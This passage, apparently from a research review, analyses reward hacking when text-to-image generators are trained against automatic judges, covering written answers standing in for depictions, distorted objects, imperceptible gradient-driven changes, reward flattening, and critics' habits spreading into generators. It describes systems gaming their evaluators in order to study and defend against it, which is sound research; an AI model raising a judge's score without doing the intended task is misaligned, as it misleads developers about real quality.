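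Adding up the scores is also lenient, like the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA. An image of a clock with only the minute hand wrong could still receive about two-thirds of the reward.

Sabour and colleagues also wrote their questions for one picture whose failure they had already seen. Training covers far more prompts: in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 182,000 questions for 10,000 training prompts. At that scale, researchers would have to tell the model that writes the questions which part of the picture must contain the answer.

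### Prompts that ask for text

Penalising all text would remove the incentive to write the answer in the image, but it would also fail correct images. Some prompts ask for text, such as a shop sign that says "open". Others imply it. Because a clock face normally has numerals, the penalty might fail a correct picture of a clock showing 4:45.

A ban would also give up a benefit of optimisation. Sabour and colleagues tested their search on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts with a category for requested text. A separate vision-language model judged 30% of FLUX.1-dev's images in that category correct. Best-of-N selection with 256 candidates raised this to 45%, and their gradient-based search reached 48%. Both methods used Skywork-VL Reward as their judge, the model that accepted the written time. The figures come from another automatic judge, not from people, but they suggest that the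 optimisation that adds unwanted text to a clock can also improve text that the prompt requests.

Ban and colleagues use a more selective rule. They observed that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, so they added detectors for this and other known exploits. A language model selects the detectors that apply to each prompt, so the text detector can stay off when the prompt calls for lettering. If an active detector finds a violation, it cancels any positive reward from the preference model, which is trained on human votes between images. An image earns nothing extra for avoiding the violation, so the detector does not become a new target for optimisation.

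This veto would not necessarily stop the exploit in the turtle picture. It acts on the preference reward and leaves untouched the separate reward from the VQA judge, which is the share of checklist questions answered "yes". Take two invented images of the wrong number of turtles, with rewards on the normalised scale that Ban and colleagues use:

| Image | Preference reward | VQA reward | Total before veto | Total after veto |
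|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong count, no lettering | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong count, "six" in lettering | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The image with lettering still scores higher. For prompts that call for a literal reading, Ban and colleagues add a reward for leaving out unwanted content, which might reverse the ranking. A detector aimed at garbled text might also miss a neatly written "six".

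Deciding prompt by prompt whether to allow text causes problems when a prompt asks for both text and a count. For "six turtles beside a sign that says 'pond'", a text detector that switches off when lettering is requested would also ignore a second sign that says "six turtles". The rule could instead be set for each question, so that the word on the sign must appear as text and the number of turtles must come from counting the animals. Methods that split prompts into atomic questions could already label each question this way, but none of the studies described here tests this.

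### Missing counts of the exploit in tuned generators

No published study appears to count how often a generator tuned on a VQA judge writes the requested content as text instead of depicting it. The closest measurement is in *StepX-OPD*, which uses prompts that neither request nor forbid text. It counts the images that contain any text and, among those, the images whose text repeats a word from the prompt, before and after several rewards are built into the same generator. Repeated prompt words are a better signal of the exploit than text in general because the exploit would produce them.

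A picture of six turtles with "turtles" written in one corner may still be correct, so the count of repeated words doesn't measure how often a judge accepted a wrong image because of the word. The before-and-after comparison also covers several rewards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a VQA judge on the lettering.

Some unrequested text appears for other reasons, so the count from the untuned generator is essential. *StepX-OPD* also describes TangPoetryBench, a 2026 benchmark whose prompts tell the generator to include no text, but 119 of its 1,280 images (about 9%) had a problem with text. The benchmark distinguishes between words leaked from the prompt and garbled characters, and only the leaked words resemble a written answer.

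*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compared several types of reward and found that unrealistic visual artefacts, including malformed objects, were common to all of them. This broader work on reward hacking does not cover images that contain written text in place of what was asked for, because lettering can be realistic and still give the judge a false reason to accept the image.

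A direct count of how often a judge accepts written text in place of the requested depiction would need prompts for which the two can disagree, such as numbers of objects or times on a clock, and images from the same generator before and after tuning. People would mark whether each depiction is correct and whether the image contains the requested answer as text. The rate of these errors would be the share of incorrect images that both contain the written answer and pass the judge. Covering the text and asking the judge again would show how many of those passes depended on it.

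## Distorted and ambiguous objects that judges accept

Judges can also accept malformed objects. A judge that answers "yes" to "is there a tennis racket?" is right if the racket's frame is bent but people still recognise it, and wrong if the shape is so distorted that people say it isn't a racket. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues, gives detailed evidence on distorted images from tuned generators, but most of it doesn't separate these two cases.

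### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro-1B, an open model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps. They repeated the training with four rewards:

- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer.
- GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to look for the objects in the prompt.
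- ORM (outcome reward model), a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt. Its score comes from the probability of its answer, so it is a VQA judge.
- HPS and GDino combined.

They tracked eight automatic scores during training. The table shows the clearest changes for the three single rewards. DeQA is a model that rates image quality.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
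|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | GDino, ORM |
| GDino | GDino | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |

The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that rates both quality and prompt match) did not rise consistently under any reward.

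The flat VQAScore is the most relevant result here because VQAScore and ORM measure nearly the same thing. If training on ORM had made the images match their prompts much better, VQAScore should have risen too. Part of the rise in ORM score may therefore come from ORM's own errors. But the published curves are weak evidence for this, since each covers only one category of prompt. For the 1B model, the ORM curve uses prompts about colour and the VQAScore curve uses prompts about objects, according to the labels on Hong and colleagues' poster. The ORM score could have risen on colour prompts while nothing changed on object prompts.

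Hong and colleagues report that training the larger Janus-Pro-7B on GDino also raised its ORM score, although ORM was not used in that run. This is some evidence of real progress, since the requested objects may have become easier to recognise, but the two scorers may instead share the same errors.

### Bent rackets and merged bodies

The images changed in ways that fit each reward. Training on HPS produced vivid colours and rich backgrounds, often so saturated that they looked unreal. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and flatter rendering.

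Distorted shapes appeared under all four rewards. For "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", the generators drew rackets that could not exist. Other distortions included duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines of the same object, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues attribute this to a shared weakness in the rewards, none of which reliably checks whether an object's parts fit together.

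A judge's failure to detect distortions doesn't by itself make them more common. If the judge gives an undistorted racket and a bent one the same score, training on that score doesn't directly favour either. The share of bent rackets could still change as a side effect of training towards something else that raises the reward, such as larger objects.

It is unclear whether training increased the distortions. Janus-Pro-1B may have produced many of them before it was tuned. Hong and colleagues illustrate them with images from tuned generators but do not count how often they occurred before and after training. Scores from other automatic evaluators moved in different directions. On WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o rates images, realism rose from 0.355 for the untuned 1B model to 0.475 after training on ORM. On EvalAlign, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image is faithful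 to reality, the score fell slightly, from 0.764 to 0.756.

### Which distortions are false passes

When a judge checks whether an image matches its prompt, a pass is false only if the image does not show what the prompt asked for. A bent racket beneath a cup matches "a cup above a tennis racket" as long as people recognise both objects, so a pass is correct even if the image is ugly.

An image of one creature with a human body and a bear's head does not satisfy the prompt "a photo of a person right of a bear", because there is no separate person to stand beside a bear. People would probably say that at least one of the two is missing, but a judge that finds a person in the body and a bear in the head would wrongly pass the image.

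Duplication falls between these cases, depending on the prompt. A figure with an extra arm is still a person. But when a prompt asks for two cups, one person may see a faint third outline behind the second cup as a flaw, while another may see it as an extra cup.

Counting distorted objects as missing ones can make a judge look much worse than it is. Suppose a judge accepts 100 images. People notice a distortion in 25 of them, and in 5 of those 25 they also say the requested object is missing. If the other 95 images match their prompts, the judge's precision is 95%. Counting every distorted image as an error would lower it to 75%.

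If a developer wants good pictures that match the prompt, a judge of prompt match measures only part of that goal, and training can raise the scores it gives while the pictures get worse. This is reward hacking with respect to the developer's goal, even if all the judge's verdicts are correct. A separate reward for quality might solve the problem, but a more accurate judge of prompt match would not.

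### What the 202 pairs measure

Hong and colleagues also tested the scorers directly. They formed 202 pairs, each with one clean and one distorted image for the same prompt, using human judgement to decide which was which. A scorer earned one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie:

accuracy = (clean image higher + ties / 2) / 202

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
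|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

ArtifactReward is the new scorer that Hong and colleagues built to detect distortions.

ORM and HPS have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS never gave both images in a pair the same score, and its accuracy was close to chance. ORM gave both images the same score in three pairs out of four, but where its scores differed, the clean image scored higher in 39 of 53 pairs (74%).

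The test can't give a false-pass rate, because it records which image is distorted but not whether each image matches its prompt. For a judge of prompt match, a tie may be the right result. ORM gave 1.0 to both images for "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", which is correct if both show the shoes and the chair. It gave 0.0 to both images for "a photo of a bird above a scissors", so neither passed. The 14 reversals may not be false passes either. In one of them, ORM gave a clean image of a handbag left of a toaster 0.60 and the distorted one 1.0, but the distorted image may still show a handbag left of a toaster.

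The pairs show that ORM is insensitive to many distortions in generated images, but not that it loses accuracy on images tuned to satisfy it. Hong and colleagues say that models generated the images, but do not name the generator or state whether the images came from before or after tuning. Testing for a loss of accuracy would require similar pairs from the same generator before and after training on ORM, with labels for prompt match as well as distortion.

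The insensitivity still matters for training because a distorted image that ties with a clean one at 1.0 earns the same reward. The reversals could do more harm. Although ORM favoured the clean image on average, training could still reinforce the kinds of distortion that it overrates.

### How ArtifactReward works and what it gained

ArtifactReward is also a VQA judge, but it asks about distortions instead of the prompt. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct without changing the model's weights. Hong and colleagues optimised only the wording of the question, starting from "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and using about 200 labelled samples. Their supplement gives the procedure, which repeats three steps:

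1. Try each candidate wording on the labelled images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Have a language model reflect on a sample of those errors and rewrite the wording.
3. Compare the old and new wordings by how much probability they give to the correct labels, and keep the best few.

The example they give of an optimised question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no", relative to both answers:

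ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

In this question, "yes" means the image has a fault, so the tendency of VQA models to answer "yes" too readily would make ArtifactReward reject good images instead of accepting bad ones.

The accuracy of 0.80 may be too high. Hong and colleagues do not state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the samples they used to optimise the question. If the two sets overlap, the question may work better on those images than on new ones.

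The question leaves out the prompt, so a clean picture of the wrong object would score well. Hong and colleagues therefore kept the existing rewards, added ArtifactReward, and trained Janus-Pro-1B again. The table gives the WISE results without and with ArtifactReward. The overall score is 0.7 × consistency with the prompt + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Overall |
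|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 |
| GDino | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 |

Adding ArtifactReward mainly improved realism, which accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the overall score for ORM. Consistency rose by only 0.013, after training on ORM alone had raised it by 0.079. If ORM had been accepting many images in which the requested object was unrecognisable, removing distortions should have improved consistency more. This suggests that ArtifactReward mainly repaired ugly images that GPT-4o already scored as matching the prompt, or that GPT-4o also accepts unrecognisable objects.

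The larger gain on EvalAlign, from 0.756 to 0.914 for ORM, is also a gain in faithfulness to reality. Aesthetic quality fell when the reward included HPS, and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour.

Once ArtifactReward is part of the reward, the generator can exploit its errors too. Before any generator had trained against it, ArtifactReward scored the distorted image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Its labelled examples cover only distortions people had already noticed, and a tuned generator may develop others. The generator might also avoid distortions by drawing fewer difficult things, such as hands or crowds. The scores on WISE and EvalAlign show no sign of this over the length of Hong and colleagues' training, but both come from other models rather than people. Since the method needs few labels, a developer could collect new failures from the tuned generator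 and optimise the question again.

### How gradients find changes people can't see

The generators in these experiments learned from scores alone. Earlier work cited by Hong and colleagues suggested that reward hacking is more likely when the generator also receives the reward model's gradient.

For a small change δ to an image x, the score is approximately

score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + sum over pixel values of (gradient × change)

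Moving every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, the score is the log-odds of "yes", and every gradient is 0.0005 in size. Moving each value by 1/255, which people would hardly notice, raises the log-odds by 1.5 and the probability of "yes" from 50% to 82%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the log-odds by about 0.002. Best-of-N selection is therefore very unlikely to find such a pattern, but the gradient shows which way to change each value.

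Raising the judge's score from 0.5 to 0.82 does little harm if the image is correct, but if the image is wrong, it can turn a rejection into a false pass without changing anything people can see. Precision then falls because a larger share of the accepted images are wrong.

Training a generator is more constrained than editing pixels directly. Training can change the pixels only through the generator's weights, which are the same for every image, so the generator may be unable to produce the exact pattern that would fool the judge on each one. It may instead learn a texture that raises the judge's score on many images, or a visible change that satisfies the question.

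### Training through a question-answering judge

*Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) used this kind of training with a VQA judge and saw visible changes of that second sort. For a question with "Yes" as the desired answer, the generator learns to minimise

loss = −log P("Yes" | image, question)

which is the same as raising a VQAScore-style probability. The main generator was FLUX.1 Schnell, which can draw an image in a single step. For the multi-step FLUX.1 Dev, the method estimates the finished image from a partly noisy one, so that the judge can read it. A run optimises a small set of added weights (LoRA) for one prompt and one question, for up to 100 updates, and takes at most three minutes.

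Some tasks gave the judge a visual instruction. To control the thickness of a cartoon's outlines, the researchers drew a red line at the bottom of each image and asked the judge, Qwen2.5-VL, whether this line represented the thickness of the outlines. Training changed the thickness, but it could also turn the black outlines red. In another task, two labelled points specified which part of the scene should be nearer the camera, and training sometimes sharply raised the ground level to satisfy the request.

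*Dual-Process Image Generation* classes both results as reward hacking and attributes them to ambiguity in the task. The raised ground was unintended but may technically meet the request, so the judge's "yes" could be correct. Similarly, a search can satisfy a loose question about a clock by writing the time on the clock's face. The red outlines are harder to classify, because the judge may have taken matching colour as evidence of matching thickness. Anyone can see the red lines and the raised ground, unlike changes to an image's pixels that are invisible to people.

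The same method produced large gains on CommonsenseT2I, a benchmark whose prompts leave a detail implicit, such as a straw looking bent in a glass of water. The training judge was Idefics2, an open vision-language model, and GPT-4o was used to check whether the final images were correct.

| Generator and prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell, original prompt | 24.4% | 44.5% |
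| FLUX.1 Schnell, expanded prompt | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| FLUX.1 Dev, original prompt | 17.8% | 41.5% |
| FLUX.1 Dev, expanded prompt | 44.2% | 58.2% |

GPT-4o rewrote the original prompts in more detail to produce the expanded ones. It also wrote the training questions, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the reward.

The reliability of these gains depends on the judges' accuracy. *Dual-Process Image Generation* reports that Idefics2 matched one person's labels on 80.9% of 1,200 images from untuned FLUX.1 Schnell, and GPT-4o matched them on 81.8%. There is no equivalent test on the tuned images, so how much accuracy Idefics2 lost on them is unknown. If GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, they could not have created the gain, because a constant false-pass rate also inflates the results before training. To explain the whole 20-point rise for Schnell with no real improvement, GPT-4o's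 false-pass rate would have had to rise by about 27 points. That seems unlikely for a model that supplied no gradients, so much of the gain is probably real.

Checks that did not rely on a VQA judge also suggest that visible improvement was possible. In a task that set the height of the horizon, a separate model that estimates the camera's perspective measured how far the horizon in each picture was from the requested height. The average gap fell from 22% to 17% of the image height over 75 images. Training on CommonsenseT2I also did not make Schnell's images less like real photographs. Their FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images, fell from 102.8 to 98.7. But because FID compares whole sets, it could miss a fine pattern that affects only the judge.

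The runs were also short, and a generator that trains for thousands of updates on thousands of questions has more chances to find a pattern that the judge overrates. *Dual-Process Image Generation* proposes using the method to find images on which vision-language models and people disagree, then training the models on those images to make them more robust.

### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), try to remove the gains that depend on tiny changes. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a small change to an image greatly alters a classifier's output. If a high score disappears when the image shifts slightly, it probably does not reflect anything people value. Their method therefore replaces the score of an image with the lowest score in its neighbourhood:

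flattened score(x) = lowest score(x + ε) over all changes ε smaller than ρ

Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so they approximate the result in one step. The method computes the gradient, moves the image a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and uses the gradient at that point to train the generator. To a first approximation,

flattened score(x) ≈ score(x) − ρ × (size of the gradient at x)

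so an image loses more where the score is steep. A second version shifts the generator's weights instead of the pixels, and the full method combines the two.

Kim and Sim trained on preference rewards, mainly HPSv2, and not on a VQA judge. In one run with Stable Diffusion 1.5, they measured the reward's sharpness as the drop from the ordinary score to the flattened score. Greater sharpness went with lower PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). Sharpness and image quality both change during training, so these correlations don't show that one caused the other.

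Their comparisons between ordinary and flattened training are stronger evidence. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3 trained with DRTune, one of four gradient methods they tested.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| Ordinary reward | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| Flattened reward | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

With the ordinary reward, HPSv2.1 rose while PickScore fell slightly, which may be a sign of reward hacking, although ImageReward also rose. Flattening returned PickScore to about its starting level and raised the other two scores further. Since the score closest to the training reward also rose, the method may improve optimisation in general as well as block exploits.

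Staying closer to the untuned generator does not explain all of the benefit of flattening. In Kim and Sim's supplement, flattening reduced the distance to the untuned images (FID) from 76 to 49 with ReFL, another gradient method, but increased it slightly with DRTune, from 89 to 93. The other scores improved with both methods.

Seventeen people also compared images from Stable Diffusion 3 and its predecessor SDXL. They preferred the images from flattened training in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality, and in 57% to 68% for how well they matched the text. Kim and Sim treat this only as supporting evidence because the study was too small for firm conclusions. The study also doesn't measure false passes, since people can prefer one of two images when both fail to match the prompt.

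Flattening should help most with errors that a small change to the pixels removes. A merged person and bear would probably remain just as ambiguous after such a change, and a large written number would still be readable, so the lowest score among nearby images could be almost as high as the original. Researchers could estimate how many of a VQA judge's false passes depend on small pixel changes by applying flattening to the loss in *Dual-Process Image Generation* and having people label the images accepted with and without it.

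## Generators trained on a judge's feedback and checked by another judge

A held-out judge can be used to check whether a gain depends on the training judge's own errors, and it is cheaper than human labels. *DreamSync* (2023) and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) both ran this check, and in both papers most of the gain remained under the second judge. Only *DreamSync* also used human evaluation.

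### DreamSync's loop and its three checks

*DreamSync* tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL. Its training prompts, 28,250 in all, came from the language model PaLM 2, which also wrote about 8.5 questions for each. A round has four steps:

1. The generator draws eight images for each prompt.
2. BLIP-2 answers the questions about each image, and VILA, a model of aesthetic quality, gives it a second score.
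3. The method keeps images on which more than 90% of BLIP-2's answers are the expected ones and VILA's score is above 0.6. If several images for a prompt qualify, it keeps the one VILA rates highest.
4. The generator trains on the kept images, and the tuned generator starts the next round.

After three rounds, further gains were small. In the first round, just over a quarter of the prompts produced an image worth keeping, and that share rose in later rounds.

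If a prompt has nine questions or fewer, one unexpected answer from BLIP-2 lowers the image's score to 89% or less, which excludes the image. BLIP-2 therefore works as a pass/fail judge on these prompts. VILA chooses among the images that pass, so the loop does not favour the ones BLIP-2 overrates most.

The table shows the results for SDXL. The last column gives the gain as a share of the points that were missing before training.

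| Questions | Who answers | Before | After | Gain | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2 (training judge) | 83.5 | 85.2 | 1.7 | 10% |
| TIFA | PaLI (held-out judge) | 90.1 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 19% |
| DSG | PaLI (held-out judge) | 83.4 | 86.3 | 2.9 | 17% |
| DSG | People | 70.9 | 74.3 | 3.4 | 12% |

Only the two TIFA rows compare BLIP-2 with another judge on the same questions. The gain PaLI measured there is 114% of BLIP-2's, so none of the improvement was lost when the judge changed. The DSG gains are 1.7 and 2 times BLIP-2's, but those ratios mean little because DSG uses different prompts, including whole paragraphs and requests from real users. Comparing PaLI with people is more useful on DSG, and people saw slightly more improvement than PaLI measured.

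*DreamSync* reports a human study, large for its time, in which 25 raters answered about eight questions on each of 1,060 images per generator, with three raters per image. An "unsure" answer counted as half correct. The largest gain, 18.5%, was in rendering text the prompt requested. DSG has no question about unrequested text, so the study could not show whether that increased too.

A smaller comparison found almost no difference between the two generators. Three of the researchers looked at pairs of images for 200 prompts and chose the one that matched the prompt better, or called a tie. SDXL scored 49.92 and the tuned generator 50.08. All three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts, and most verdicts were ties. The 3.4-point gain in the larger study amounts to about one more correct answer for every four images, which is easy to overlook when comparing whole pictures.

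These results are good evidence that the generator improved, but they provide much less evidence about whether BLIP-2 lost accuracy, because the optimisation was weak. The share of TIFA images on which BLIP-2 gave every expected answer rose from 45.5% to 49.2%, which multiplies the odds of a pass by only 1.16. If training had only reweighted the generator's images, a false-pass rate of 15% would have risen to 17%. People would have to label several thousand wrong images to detect a change that small.

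PaLI's scores also suggest how lenient a judge can be while still reporting a gain of about the right size. On the DSG questions, PaLI's score was 12.5 points higher than people's before training and 12.0 points higher afterwards. If PaLI and people had scored the same images, PaLI would have passed at least 43% of the details that people failed before training, and at least 47% afterwards. These are rough estimates, since PaLI saw four images per prompt and people saw one. They are also minimums, so they do not show that PaLI's false-pass rate rose.

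### Correcting one detail at a time

In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, the judge, called the critic, is Qwen3-VL-32B. It answers atomic questions about each image, describes what went wrong and writes a better prompt. The training method, Hindsight Twins (HinT), teaches the generator from the description and the new prompt instead of from a score.

Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. Correcting the prompt is no help, because it already says "four". The critic therefore has to write a fuller description of the scene, and it tends to add things nobody requested, such as a mossy log. HinT separates the correction from these additions as follows:

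1. The critic writes its description with a gap where the failed detail belongs.
2. The method fills the gap once with the intended detail ("four brown monkeys") and once with what the image shows ("three brown monkeys"). The two descriptions are the twins.
3. It adds noise to the failed image. A copy of the generator from the start of the round then predicts how to remove that noise, once for each twin and once for the user's prompt.
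4. The generator learns to respond to the user's prompt with the prediction

target = v(prompt) + λ × 2σ × [v(intended) − v(observed)]

Here v is the prediction for a given text, σ is the noise level from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The log appears in both twins, so its effect should cancel in the subtraction. Some of the effect can remain because a text encoder's representation of "log" also depends on the words around it, so HinT copies the representations outside the gap from one twin to the other.

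If the critic accepts an image, HinT drops the bracketed term and the generator learns to keep doing what it did. HinT therefore doesn't correct false passes (wrong images that the critic accepts), whereas training on a pass/fail reward makes them more common. The critic's false-pass rate can still rise under HinT. Suppose the critic accepts 9 of 60 wrong images (15%) and rejects the other 51. If training repairs half of the rejected ones and changes nothing else, 9 of the remaining 34.5 wrong images are false passes, or 26%. A repair can also produce another wrong image that the critic accepts, which later rounds would then preserve.

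### The gains under Qwen and InternVL

The main test used Soft-TIFA's geometric mean on GenEval 2, with two judges. Qwen3-VL-8B is smaller than the critic but from the same model family, so it may share the critic's errors. InternVL3.5-38B comes from another family.

| Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gain | InternVL3.5-38B | Gain | InternVL gain / Qwen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 10.8 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 8.8 | 81% |
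| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 11.1 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 12.5 | 113% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 1.9 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 3.0 | 158% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, new training prompts | 31.8 → 49.0 | 17.2 | 48.8 → 62.8 | 14.0 | 81% |

In the first three rows, the generator trained on half of the 800 GenEval 2 prompts and the judges scored its images for the other half. In the last row, it trained on 800 newly written prompts and the judges scored its images for the whole benchmark. The FLUX.2-klein gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, so its ratio is not informative.

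Whether Qwen-Image-2512 lost any of its gain under InternVL depends on the scale. In points, the gain under InternVL is 81% of the gain under Qwen, which would suggest that about a fifth of it came from errors specific to Qwen judges. But InternVL gave the untuned generator a much higher score, which left less room to rise. As a share of the missing points, the gain in the first row is 16% under Qwen and 18% under InternVL.

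Scores by type of question are more informative. In a further run on Qwen-Image-2512, which trained and tested on the same 800 prompts, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports the share of correct answers for each skill:

| Skill | Gain under Qwen | Gain under InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| Counts | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Verbs | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| Positions | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Objects | −0.5 | −0.1 |

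For attributes, counts and verbs, InternVL's gain is 86% or 87% of Qwen's. An exploit that fooled only Qwen models would probably have affected one skill more than the others. For example, numbers written in the images would have inflated Qwen's gain on counts. There is no sign of that, but this comparison would not detect written numbers that both judges accept.

The same experiments include ordinary reinforcement learning, with the share of questions the critic marks as satisfied as the reward. This hardly changed the generators when they made one image per prompt. With four images per prompt, Qwen-Image-2512 gained 6.0 points under Qwen3-VL-8B and 4.7 under InternVL, so 78% of the gain carried over to InternVL.

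One experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reversed the roles, with InternVL as the critic and Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The score rose by 5.8 points instead of 11.1. Either the Qwen judge favours a generator that learned from a Qwen critic, or InternVL gives less useful corrections. An InternVL score for that run would help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report one.

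GenEval provides a different kind of check because its object detector should not count the written word "three" as three objects. Overall GenEval scores rose for all three generators: from 73.9 to 77.3 for Qwen-Image-2512, from 67.3 to 74.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and from 76.4 to 77.5 for FLUX.2-klein. However, GenEval is less reliable on newer generators.

### How a critic's taste passes into the generator

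Half of the test prompts have ten words or fewer, but the critic's revisions typically have 22 to 25 words. Depending on the generator, 59% to 74% of the revisions mention a setting or lighting that the user did not ask for.

To test whether a generator picks up such additions as habits, the researchers gave three versions of the critic different instructions: one had to describe every scene in warm sunset light, another in cold light, and the third as a faded vintage photograph. On identical images, these versions still agreed with the ordinary critic on about 99% of pass/fail decisions. InternVL then answered questions such as "Is the scene lit by warm, golden sunset light?" about the tuned generators' images.

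The researchers also put varying amounts of the critic's rewriting back into HinT's training target, producing a series of generators that differ only in that amount. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the sunset critic. The last column is InternVL's average probability of "yes" to the sunset question.

| Weight of the rewriting, relative to the correction | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-38B | Sunset light |
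|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 19.6 | 35.4 | 2.2% |
| None (HinT) | 30.2 | 47.2 | 2.4% |
| One quarter | 28.2 | 46.4 | 95.4% |
| One half | 23.6 | 42.0 | 99.5% |
| Equal | 16.0 | 33.5 | 99.6% |

At one quarter, the generator gives nearly every scene sunset light, yet its score rises sharply under both judges, by 8.6 points with Qwen and 11.0 with InternVL. The judges could both be right, since the images may well show the correct number of monkeys and no GenEval 2 question covers the light.

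A developer who chose by score alone could even prefer the generator that makes far more vintage images. A rival method to HinT contrasts the critic's full revision with a description of the failed image in the user's words. On FLUX.2-klein with the vintage critic, this method raised the Qwen score from 23.5 to 28.5, but it also raised the vintage rate from 4% to 94%. HinT kept the rate at 3% but scored only 24.4.

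HinT with the ordinary critic also had a side effect, raising the share of plain backgrounds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 62% to 76% after six rounds and to 83% after nine. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* treats this as a good sign, since rival methods filled the background with scenery. But the prompts didn't ask for plainer pictures either, and Hong and colleagues saw a similar drift towards simple scenes when they trained on ORM. Objects on a plain background are probably easier to draw correctly. They may also be easier for any judge to count, in which case some of the gain under both judges would come from the questions becoming easier to answer.

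A critic's habits spread because it repeats them. When the researchers replaced half of the critiques with ones written for other failed prompts, HinT kept more than three-quarters of its gain and no new style appeared. Random mistakes largely cancel out, but a preference for sunsets pushes in the same direction every time. Likewise, a judge that consistently accepts one kind of wrong image should do more harm in training than one that makes the same number of scattered errors.

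The sunset experiment covers only critics whose written descriptions the generator learns from. A judge that returns only a score can't pass on a preference through descriptions, but it could still do so by scoring sunset images higher. The habit rates come from models rather than people, but they are probably about right, because Qwen3-VL-8B gave nearly the same answers as InternVL on 12,000 images and sunset light is easy to recognise.

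### What agreement between two judges establishes

Suppose training adds ten passes per 100 images under the training judge. Six of the new passes are correct, two are wrong images that only the training judge passes, and two are wrong images that both judges pass. The held-out judge therefore records eight new passes, or 80% of the original gain, although only 60% of that gain is real. The share would still be 80% if all or none of those eight images were correct.

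A gain confirmed by the second judge therefore can't have come entirely from exploits peculiar to the training judge. This check is especially useful for methods that use gradients, where a pattern people can't see may affect one model and not another. The gain could still come from errors that both judges make, even if they belong to different model families. The sticky-note photographs in SCAM, for example, misled LLaVA, Gemma and Llama models.

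A second judge also catches more if something besides the model changes. *DreamSync* also changed the prompts and questions when it moved to DSG. This makes the sizes of the gains harder to compare, but it tests whether the improvement extends beyond the training material. But PaLM 2 wrote both the training questions and the DSG questions, so the two sets may leave out the same things. The people in the study also answered those questions, so they could not report changes the questions didn't cover.

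Neither paper measures how the training judge's error rate changed. Doing so requires human labels on images from before and after training. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has no human labels. *DreamSync* has human answers for both SDXL and the tuned generator, but reports only their averages and compares them with PaLI's. Running BLIP-2 on the same images and questions would have given its false-pass rate before and after tuning, with little extra work.

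The labels matter because the two judges score the same images differently. For images from the untuned Qwen-Image-2512, Qwen3-VL-8B gives 33.9 and InternVL gives 50.4. Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA with the Qwen judge already exceeded the human pass rate for every generator they tested. If that holds here, InternVL, the more lenient judge and the one that confirmed the gain, is further from human judgements than Qwen is.

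### Blind votes on a generator trained with a checklist

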